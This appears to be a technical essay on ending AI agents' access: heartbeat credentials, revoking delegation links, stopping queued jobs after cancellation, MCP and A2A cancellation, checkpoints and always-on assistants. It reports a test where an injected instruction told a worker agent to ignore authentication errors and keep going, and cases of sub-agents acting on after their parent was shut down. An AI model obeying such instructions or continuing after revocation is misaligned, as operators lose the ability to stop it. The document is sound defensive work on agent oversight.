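The harness can detect a crash when regular messages stop arriving. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent as unreachable if it receives no message for 2.5 times the agent's reporting interval, which allows for one lost message and some delay. With a 10-second interval, the harness would detect the crash after 25 seconds and could then revoke the sub-agents' credentials. The harness's cleanup may also fail. *AgentEvolver* (2026) keeps a list of any agents it couldn't shut down before the deadline, along with the errors, so that somebody can deal with them.

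Even with these steps, the harness must still find and stop every orphan. Deochake, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gives the example of a coding assistant with 50 sub-agents. An operator notices that the assistant is introducing security flaws and shuts it down, but the sub-agents have OAuth tokens valid for an hour, so they keep changing and deploying code.

### Heartbeat credentials

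*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials for sub-agents that work only while the parent keeps sending short signed messages called heartbeats. The parent signs one at regular intervals and includes the number of the current interval. The sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. If the parent stops sending them, the sub-agent's credential soon becomes useless.

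The service checks that the heartbeat is recent by its own clock, that the parent's signature is genuine, and that the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent. The sub-agent must also use its own key to sign a random number from the service, which prevents a thief from reusing an old proof. The service can do all this without contacting the issuer, because it needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

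In Temporal, the program doing the work sends heartbeats to show that it is still running. Here the parent agent sends them, and if they stop, all the agents below it lose access.

Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the service accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old. The sub-agent keeps its access longest if the parent stops just after signing one:

```
10:00:00  parent signs a heartbeat and stops
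10:00:30  heartbeat is three intervals old     accepted
10:00:40  heartbeat is four intervals old      refused
10:00:41  refusal if the service's clock is one second slow
```

The service counts whole intervals, so a heartbeat that is 39 seconds old still counts as three intervals old. This adds one interval to the 30-second limit. If *W* is the maximum age, Δ the heartbeat interval and ε the largest difference between the two clocks, the sub-agent can continue for at most

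*W* + Δ + ε = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

If the parent stops just before its next heartbeat is due, the sub-agent keeps its access for only a little over 30 seconds. A service with a fast clock ends access sooner, but it may refuse sub-agents whose parent is still running.

### The swarm experiments

Deochake tested the system with agents that used GPT-4o-mini to review code, query databases and run commands in an isolated environment. In one experiment, five workers were making tool calls continuously when Deochake shut down their parent. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls over 11.9 seconds and then none, which was within the experiment's theoretical limit of 20 seconds.

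Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats shortened the workers' access without slowing them down. At the 10-second interval Deochake recommends, the same workers could make about 160 calls before the 40-second limit. A chart in the paper shows zero calls after revocation for heartbeats because it counts only calls made after this window ends. If the workers can delete data, 40 seconds is enough time to do damage.

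In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds of the root shutting down. This requires a service to verify the whole chain up to the root, so its work grows with the number of levels. If the service checked only the immediate parent, a surviving coordinator could keep its own workers authorized after the root had stopped.

In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was safety rules in the agent's own software, the worker made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it still made ten attempts, but the service refused them all. This matches the result for cancelled approvals, where checks outside the model were much more reliable than relying on the model to stop.

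Deochake also simulated a thief who had copied a sub-agent's key and latest heartbeat. The thief and the real sub-agent both had access while the parent was running, and both lost it 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation. Deochake reports this as 295 times less exposure than with a one-hour OAuth token, although 3,600 divided by 13.2 is about 273.

The choice of comparison matters more than that discrepancy. The paper's other headline figure, a 90-fold improvement, compares a 40-second limit with a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Compared with a five-minute credential, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A harness that can revoke tokens within 30 seconds, as Artis proposes, would end access slightly sooner than heartbeats as long as the network is working. But heartbeats still end access when the service can't reach the issuer.

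### What heartbeats assume and what they cost

The parent's signing key must stay secret. Anyone who steals it can create heartbeats indefinitely, and every service then needs a network connection to receive the instruction to reject the key. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is stored in secure hardware, which a small company may not have set up for its agents.

Somebody also has to stop the parent, because heartbeats, like automatic lease renewals, show only that a program is still running. It would be safer for the harness to hold the signing keys, use a different key for each task, and stop signing when the task ends.

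A parent can supposedly cut off a single sub-agent by stopping its heartbeats. But all sub-agents of the same parent receive the same heartbeat, so a sibling could pass it to the one that was cut off. To cut off one compromised sub-agent reliably, the harness would need a separate heartbeat key for that sub-agent or some other way to revoke its credential.

The main drawback comes when a healthy parent loses its connection. The service can't distinguish a lost connection from a shutdown, so it refuses every sub-agent after about 40 seconds without heartbeats. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work. For the bug fix, it would usually only mean rerunning some tests.

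Occasional lost heartbeats do little harm. In a simulation with 100 sub-agents, the service refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. But an outage usually loses many messages in a row, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a real group of agents would freeze. The delivery method also matters. When each agent forwarded heartbeats to three random others, the heartbeats never reached about 11% of the agents.

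The harness can send heartbeats by two routes, sign some in advance, or allow a grace period. A grace period of three intervals would raise the worst case from 41 to 71 seconds. Signing heartbeats in advance can also extend access, because sub-agents that already have them can keep using them after the parent stops. Sending heartbeats by two routes doesn't extend access, so it seems the better first choice.

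Heartbeats add little computing overhead. Creating and checking a proof took 0.26 milliseconds in Deochake's faster implementation, and heartbeats for 1,000 sub-agents would use about 16 kilobytes a second. However, each service has to add the check, so a harness can't use heartbeats with an outside service that accepts only ordinary tokens.

### Sub-agents with two parents

Deochake's system assumes that each agent has one parent. Suppose a release agent, which prepares new versions of the program, uses the same test agent as the bug-fixing agent. When the bug fix ends, the test agent should lose the access it got for the bug fix but keep what it needs for the release.

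C++ has a similar arrangement called shared ownership. Several `shared_ptr` objects can own one resource, and C++ releases it when the last owner disappears:

```cpp
auto bug_fix = std::make_shared<Access>();   // one owner
auto release = bug_fix;                      // two owners
bug_fix.reset();                             // access continues
release.reset();                             // last owner gone: released
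```

EffGen counts references to language models that several sub-agents share, and unloads a model only when nothing refers to it. For permissions, counting owners isn't enough. If the bug-fixing agent gave the test agent write access and the release agent gave it only read access, a single shared permission object would keep both kinds of access until the release ended. A cycle can also keep the count above zero, as with Rust's `Rc`, so two agents that delegate to each other could keep each other authorized after everyone else has withdrawn permission.

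Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, therefore revoke individual delegation links. An agent keeps a permission as long as at least one unbroken chain of links connects it to a trusted starting point, here the developer:

```
              developer
             /         \
    bug-fix agent   release agent
             \         /
             test agent
```

To find out who loses access, VERA compares the agents the developer can reach before and after removing a link. If *G* is the original graph and *e* is the link, the agents that lose access are

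reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

where the backslash means "except those in".

| Link withdrawn | Agents still reachable | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-fix agent to test agent | Bug-fix, release and test | None |
| Developer to bug-fix agent | Release and test | Bug-fix |
| Both links to the test agent | Bug-fix and release | Test |

When the bug fix ends, the harness withdraws the developer's link to the bug-fixing agent. The test agent keeps its access through the release agent. Each link covers one permission, so if only the bug-fixing agent had passed on write access, the test agent would lose write access but could still read.

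In the last row of the table, removing either link to the test agent on its own cuts off no agent, but removing both leaves the test agent without a parent. A program that checks each removal separately against the original graph and combines the results will miss this loss of access. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases in random graphs. A harness that ends several grants at once should remove all the links before checking which agents are still connected.

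### Cutting off too much or too little

A simpler system might revoke everything below a withdrawn link. In the example, ending the bug fix would then also stop the test agent's work for the release. xChk's cascade follows the single parent recorded for each agent, so it would presumably have the same problem if several agents shared a sub-agent.

The opposite mistake happens when one company can't see into another's system. If the test agent has passed work to an agent at a supplier, a cascade that stops at the company's boundary will leave the supplier's agent authorized.

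Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, each 20 times. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then simulated withdrawing 1,960 links. A full cascade, which revokes everything below the link, gave the right answer in only 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49%. In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent still had another parent. VERA kept the shared agent authorized in all 320, while the full cascade cut it off every time.

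VERA's perfect score follows from the test's design, because Liu and colleagues use VERA's rule to define the right answer. They also wrote the workflows, so the test doesn't show how often agents share sub-agents in practice. Better evidence comes from their search of 28 open-source applications, where 31 of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted had at least one component with several parents. The graphs show the order in which parts of a program run, which doesn't always match who delegated permission to whom. Still, they suggest that a harness designer shouldn't assume each sub-agent has only one parent.

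In VERA, the organisation that delegates a permission signs the link, and the organisation that receives it signs a list of all the links it has accepted. Without that list, somebody could hide a surviving link to make an agent look disconnected. In a test of this attack, VERA rejected all 40 attempts. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the agents affected by a revocation took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took 464 milliseconds. A service does this once when a revocation arrives, not on every call.

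But VERA doesn't deliver the revocation, so a service that hasn't received it will keep accepting the agent. VERA's rule also lets an agent keep its access as long as one parent survives. That doesn't work for a company that requires approval from both the development and release teams, because the test agent should lose access when either team withdraws its approval. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) separately covers another problem, agents that replace themselves with modified copies.

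### Keeping a record of who granted what

A list of current permissions isn't enough to determine what should happen after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export, after which the company removes its manager agent. The export must not run if the exporting agent got its permission only through the manager, but it may run if the company also granted the permission directly. Before the manager's removal, the list of permissions is identical in both cases.

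The missing information grows quickly as the delegation chain gets longer. If a company delegates a permission along a chain of ten agents, there are 45 possible extra links that wouldn't change who has access today, but any of them could affect who keeps it after a later revocation. Allowing each agent only one parent makes the record much smaller, but a shared agent then has no second grant to preserve its access if the first is revoked.

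Choi and colleagues tested whether language models could keep this record themselves. The models answered questions about pairs of cases that looked alike but required opposite decisions. With an exact record of the grants, Qwen3.6 got 94 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 4 got 88. When the models relied on notes they had updated as events arrived, the scores fell to 57 and 61. In a separate test, Qwen proposed eight unauthorized actions, and a check outside the model blocked them all. The harness or the issuer should therefore keep the record and enforce it.

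For the bug fix, it is simpler not to share a test agent. The bug-fixing agent and the release agent can each start their own, with its own credential and a single parent. Some tests may run twice, but ending one task can't interrupt the other. A heartbeat or a tree of tokens is then enough to end each test agent's access.

That isn't always possible, for instance when another company runs the test agent. The agent could then hold a separate credential from each parent, so that the bug fix's credential stops working when the fix ends. But it would still hold both credentials while the two tasks overlap, and a malicious instruction in the bug-fix request could lead it to use the release credential. This is a version of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The harness, not the model, should therefore attach the right credential to each request.

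## Root-scoped quiescence: work and state that outlive the session

The bug-fixing agent and its test agent have stopped, and the harness has revoked their credentials. The nightly check is still scheduled, as the developer intended. But the session may also have left behind things nobody intended, such as a release waiting in another company's queue. Revoking the agent's token doesn't necessarily stop them.

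In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang define a carrier as anything that can preserve, pass on or use a permission. A carrier can be a credential, a scheduled job or a half-finished operation at another company.

### What can carry access past the end of a session

The bug fix could leave any of these carriers behind:

| Carrier | Example | Does revoking the original token stop it? |
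|---|---|---|
| Queued job | A request to publish the fix, waiting at a hosting company | Only if the company checks that token again when it runs the job |
| Timer | The nightly check | Only if each run uses that token |
| Webhook, an address that a service contacts when something happens | A message to an outside server whenever the code changes | Usually not, because the service sends the message itself |
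| Reservation | A release slot that the hosting company holds until someone confirms it | Only if confirming the slot requires the token |
| New credential | A key for publishing releases, which the agent created | Only if the issuer links the two, as Vault does |
| Saved approval | Consent to edit one folder without asking again | No |
| Copied secret | A database password in the transcript | No, unless the copy is of the revoked token itself |

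If the nightly check uses the bug fix's token instead of its own, every run will fail after the harness revokes that token. A developer who stops getting reports from the check may then conclude that the bug is gone.

A saved approval has no effect while the agent has no access, but it applies again as soon as the harness issues a write token for another task in the same repository. To prevent this, the harness could store each approval with the grant it belongs to and delete them together.

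### A queued job that acts after everything has stopped

Zhu and Wang give an example in which every usual sign suggests that the work is over. Applied to the bug fix, with invented times, it looks like this:

```
10:18  agent reserves a release slot and queues a job to use it
10:19  hosting company's queue accepts the job
10:20  developer cancels the task          success
10:20  harness revokes the agent's token   success
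10:20  agent's process exits               success
10:25  hosting company's worker runs the job and publishes the release
```

At 10:20 the cancellation reached the agent, the token stopped working, and the program ended, all as intended. But the hosting company had already accepted the job, and its worker program didn't need the agent's token to run it. A gate such as SoundGate wouldn't have helped, because the agent still had permission when it queued the job.

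The hosting company could shut down the worker, but the worker may also be publishing releases for another project that has its own permission. As with a test agent that has two parents, ending one task shouldn't interrupt the other.

### Retiring a grant step by step

Zhu and Wang's protocol aims for what they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the original grant from which other permissions derive, here the developer's permission for the bug fix. Quiescence means that this grant can't cause any new change. It is "root-scoped" because it covers only this grant, so work under other grants can continue.

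The protocol starts at the issuer, which keeps a permanent record of each grant's current numbered epoch. To end the bug-fix task, the issuer retires epoch 4 and moves to epoch 5. From then on, it refuses to create, extend or pass on any access under epoch 4. It also finalizes the list of services and messages that the shutdown must cover. Existing credentials may still work at this point, and queued jobs may still run.

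Each service on the list then sets a fence against new changes under epoch 4. The hosting company would refuse to publish the release even though the job was already queued. Some requests will arrive after the issuer retires the epoch but before a service has set its fence. The service may accept these, but it must sign a receipt for each one and confirm that nothing further can follow from it. Each service compares requests only with its own fence, so the services' clocks don't have to agree for this step.

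The services also have to account for messages in transit. Suppose a build service reports that its outgoing queue is empty, having just sent a job to the hosting company. The hosting company reports that its incoming queue is empty, because the job hasn't arrived yet. Both reports are true, but a job still exists. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique number and checks that

sent = accepted ∪ refused ∪ expired,

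with every message in exactly one of the three sets on the right. The program compares the numbers themselves, because equal totals could hide one lost message and one duplicate. If a service accepted a message, its report must also cover the job that resulted.

A verifier combines the reports and gives one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning for the bug fix |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and the grant can't cause a new change at any listed service |
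| Not quiescent | Something is still live, such as a job that the hosting company could run |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, but the verifier knows of nothing live |

Waiting longer never turns either of the last two outcomes into the first. If the hosting company doesn't answer, the result stays indeterminate no matter how many times the harness repeats the request.

Zhu and Wang also prove that a better verifier could not avoid the indeterminate outcome. If the hosting company can neither list its queued jobs nor block old ones, the harness cannot distinguish an empty queue from one that contains a delayed job. A verifier that always reports success when the queue is empty must therefore sometimes report success when it isn't. An indeterminate result at least gives the developer a reason to contact the hosting company or replace the credential its worker uses.

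The nightly check can keep running after the shutdown if the developer has given it a separate grant that is sufficient by itself. The service has to reauthorize the check under that grant, for the same remaining work and with no broader access. Relabeling the job isn't enough. If the check needs both grants, it has to stop when the bug fix ends. Giving the check its own grant from the beginning avoids the need to reauthorize it.

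### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 prepared cases, and the outcome matched their expectation in all 17. In the central comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the harness tried to stop it:

| What the harness did | Late actions that went through |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 of 2 |
| Also retired the grant at the issuer | 1 of 1 |
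| Also put up a fence at the service | 0 of 2 |

The worker and its action were the same each time, so the fence caused the difference in outcome. A fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded the records before the grant ended. In two other cases, Zhu and Wang left out a fence or the evidence from a service, and the verifier correctly reported "indeterminate". The 17 matches include cases where a late action was expected to get through.

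A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then corrupted the records in 44 ways, for instance by moving a message send to after the grant had ended, and recalculated the checksums each time so that the change wouldn't be obvious. The checker rejected all 44 corrupted records.

The tests didn't use a live provider. The worker was a real program, but its "actions" were entries in a local file. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but they don't show whether a real hosting company could support the protocol. The company would have to record which grant each job depends on, list unfinished work and sign receipts. Few companies are likely to offer all of this soon, so for now a developer who used the protocol with outside services would probably get an "indeterminate" result most of the time.

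The list of services also has to be complete, or the verifier could report success while a job was still waiting at an unlisted service. To rule that out, the harness would need to restrict the agent's network connections, as with SoundGate.

### Why MCP and A2A cancellation proves less

Two widely used standards let a harness cancel remote work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another, possibly at a different company.

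Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a tool server can return a task ID for a long job instead of making the caller wait for the result. If the caller asks to cancel, the server must acknowledge the request, but it decides whether and when to stop. The task can still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and it can finish normally. The harness therefore can't treat an acknowledgement as proof that the tool no longer needs or uses its access.

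The specification also lets the caller delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. That saves space, but a harness should keep the task number if it will need to check whether the work ended. MCP's July 2026 revision removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both standards. A harness that has lost the number can't recover it by requesting a list of running tasks from the server.

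A2A does let a caller list its tasks, but cancellation is no more certain. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an attempt that may fail, for example because the task has already finished. The caller also gets only a task number and a series of states, not the other agent's tools or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). If the remote agent has queued a job with a third company, the harness can't learn anything about that job from a "canceled" state. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks, tells developers to expect no more updates on a cancelled task, but a queued job can run without sending any.

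A2A's webhooks can also carry access past the end of a session. A caller can register an address where the remote agent sends task updates, and this setting must last until the task is complete or someone deletes it. The remote agent includes a credential supplied by the caller so that the receiver can recognise its messages. Revoking the bug fix's repository token does not revoke that credential. The harness should create a separate credential for each webhook, allow it only to deliver updates, and revoke it when deleting the webhook setting.

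A server can't promise to stop an email it has already sent, so it would be unfair to fault either standard for not guaranteeing cancellation. Zhu and Wang also accept that remote cancellation has to be cooperative. A cancellation is still worth sending because it may stop the task cleanly, but the harness should also end the access itself.

### Resuming a saved session

A harness can save a session as a checkpoint instead of ending it, then restore it later. A token in the checkpoint still works unless it has expired or the issuer has revoked it. If the checkpoint also includes the list of approvals that the harness itself enforces, restoring it brings back any approvals the user has since withdrawn.

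A spent budget can come back in the same way. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and has spent $70 when someone restores a checkpoint from the start of the task. If the checkpoint includes the remaining budget, the agent has $100 again and can spend $170 in total. Copying an agent can also raise the total. In an example from *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. If each inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200.

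Zhu and Wang, who also wrote that paper, designed their solution for agents that rewrite their own code and sometimes return to an earlier version. A restored version counts as a new agent, even if every byte is identical to the old one, so it gets a new number and needs a new authorization decision. A ledger outside the agent records what earlier versions spent, and restoring one doesn't refund that money. In RAII terms, the constructor has to run again, because restoring an object's contents doesn't reacquire the resource it once held.

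Zhu and Wang ran 32 test decisions through two versions of the interface. All 64 results, including 36 refusals, were as expected. They also connected the system to one modified agent from each of two public projects, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves its own code. After a restart, the system accepted the new version and refused its predecessor. Like the quiescence tests, these tests mainly show that the software follows its own rules.

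An ordinary harness can use a simpler version of the rule. If the developer stops work on the bug at 5 p.m., the harness saves the conversation and revokes the token. When the developer resumes the next morning, the harness confirms that the task is still open and issues a new token. The agent can continue from the saved conversation, but it had no access overnight. If the developer never returns, the token has already been revoked, so removing it doesn't depend on a cleanup step at the end of the session.

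### Keeping secrets out of the agent's memory

Saving a conversation is riskier if it contains a secret. Suppose the developer pastes a database password into the chat so the agent can look up one record. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces where such a secret can go: the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, code it writes and error messages. The harness can revoke the repository token when the fix ends, but the password works until somebody changes it at the database. Months later, a malicious instruction could still lead the agent to retrieve it from its memory.

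Kenney and colleagues, who work at Corvic AI, tested their company's own solution, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code chooses a named connection, and software the agent cannot access adds the secret to requests sent to that connection's address, so the code never receives the secret.

Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks, and the vault passed all of them. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential. They found no secrets in the program's settings or common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. They did not test redirects or a compromised destination, and a test this small, run by the product's maker, can't rule out other leaks.

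One connection failed without leaking its key. The vault put the key for an economic data service in a request header, but the service expected it as a URL parameter and refused the request. Keeping secrets in one place doesn't guarantee that each service will get them in the form it requires.

This design makes it easier to end access, because the harness can locate the secret and a restored transcript contains only the connection's name. But if the connection stays on, an agent that remembers its name from the bug fix could use it in the next task without ever seeing the password. None of the 16 checks covered what happens when a task ends, so a harness that uses such a vault should also detach the connection then.

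The vault doesn't reduce the breadth of permissions. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25, using judgement rather than measurement. Their rating for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

### What is a scope for an assistant that never finishes?

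A bug fix eventually ends, even if people disagree about when, but some newer assistants do work that has no such end. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026 to compete with Meta's Muse. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each dot gets its own cloud computer. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot can keep working between conversations, using that computer and the apps a user connects.

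OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots can take on "ongoing responsibilities". A dot might watch for apartments within a user's budget, notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or find that a television the user bought is now cheaper and request a refund. The refund request ends when the shop answers. The apartment search ends when the user signs a lease, though the dot may not find out. Watching the bill could go on for years.

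A single grant for everything the dot does would never end. It seems better to treat each responsibility as a separate scope, with its own grant. The harness could then end access after each action, after each session or when the user stops renewing it:

| Access lasts for | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Purchases and refund requests | Too many questions if the dot has to check something every hour |
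| One session | Work the user supervises | Stops background work, unless each background run counts as a session |
| A fixed period, renewable by the user | Searching and monitoring | Access continues until the next renewal date after the user loses interest |

OpenAI already requires approval for some individual actions. In its example, the dot requests the refund only after the user agrees. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. Asking each time works well for purchases because they are fairly rare and a mistake costs money. Asking before each run of an hourly apartment search would mean 24 questions a day, and the user would soon approve them without reading.

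ChatGPT's app permission settings control when ChatGPT reads or acts, but don't change the permissions granted at the provider, such as the company that runs the user's email (OpenAI, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). The user grants those separately, by signing in to the provider and reviewing what the app requests (OpenAI, *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*). If a thief stole the connection's token, as happened with Drift, a setting that makes ChatGPT ask first wouldn't stop the thief from using the token outside ChatGPT.

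If access ended with each conversation, the apartment search would stop as soon as the user closed the window. The harness could instead treat each background check as a short session with its own token, as GitHub does for each run of the nightly check. If a check takes two minutes and runs every hour, the dot would hold a working token for 48 minutes a day, or about 3% of the time. This protects mainly against theft of a single token because, as with Drift, an attacker who controls the part of the system that obtains new tokens could get them too.

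With periodic renewal, the user has to confirm at set intervals that they still want a dot to have a given responsibility. If the interval is 30 days and the user finds an apartment at a random point in it, the unwanted access lasts 15 days on average and 30 at most. If each hourly search uses a two-minute token, a token would be valid for only 12 hours in total over those 15 days. A dot shouldn't be able to renew its own responsibilities, because an hourly search looks active whether or not anyone still reads the results.

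Renewals also take the user's attention. Someone with ten responsibilities and a 30-day period would get about 120 requests a year, which is tolerable if each one clearly lists what the dot can reach. A weekly period would bring more than 500. Monthly renewal for read access, with separate approval for spending money or contacting strangers, seems a reasonable compromise, though the right period depends on how sensitive the account is.

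OpenAI lets users pause a dot at any time. That should stop new work, but the connections presumably stay in place so the dot can resume later. To end a responsibility permanently, a user has to disconnect the accounts it used, unless another responsibility still needs them. It may be hard to tell whether one does if the same email connection serves both the apartment search and the internet bill, which is a practical reason to give each responsibility its own grant.

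Access to websites can also outlast the task. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in using a password manager, so users don't have to paste passwords into the chat. After a sign-in, a website normally gives the browser a session cookie, a small credential that keeps it signed in. Revoking the dot's access to the password manager would prevent new sign-ins, but the cookie on the dot's computer could still work until it expires or someone signs out.

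Memory can outlast all of these credentials. OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from information in connected apps when memory is on, although some sensitive sources block this. If the dot read the user's emailed payslips to set a budget for the apartment search, disconnecting the email account would stop it from reading the next payslip. But the salary might stay in its memory, and the dot could mention it to a landlord months later.
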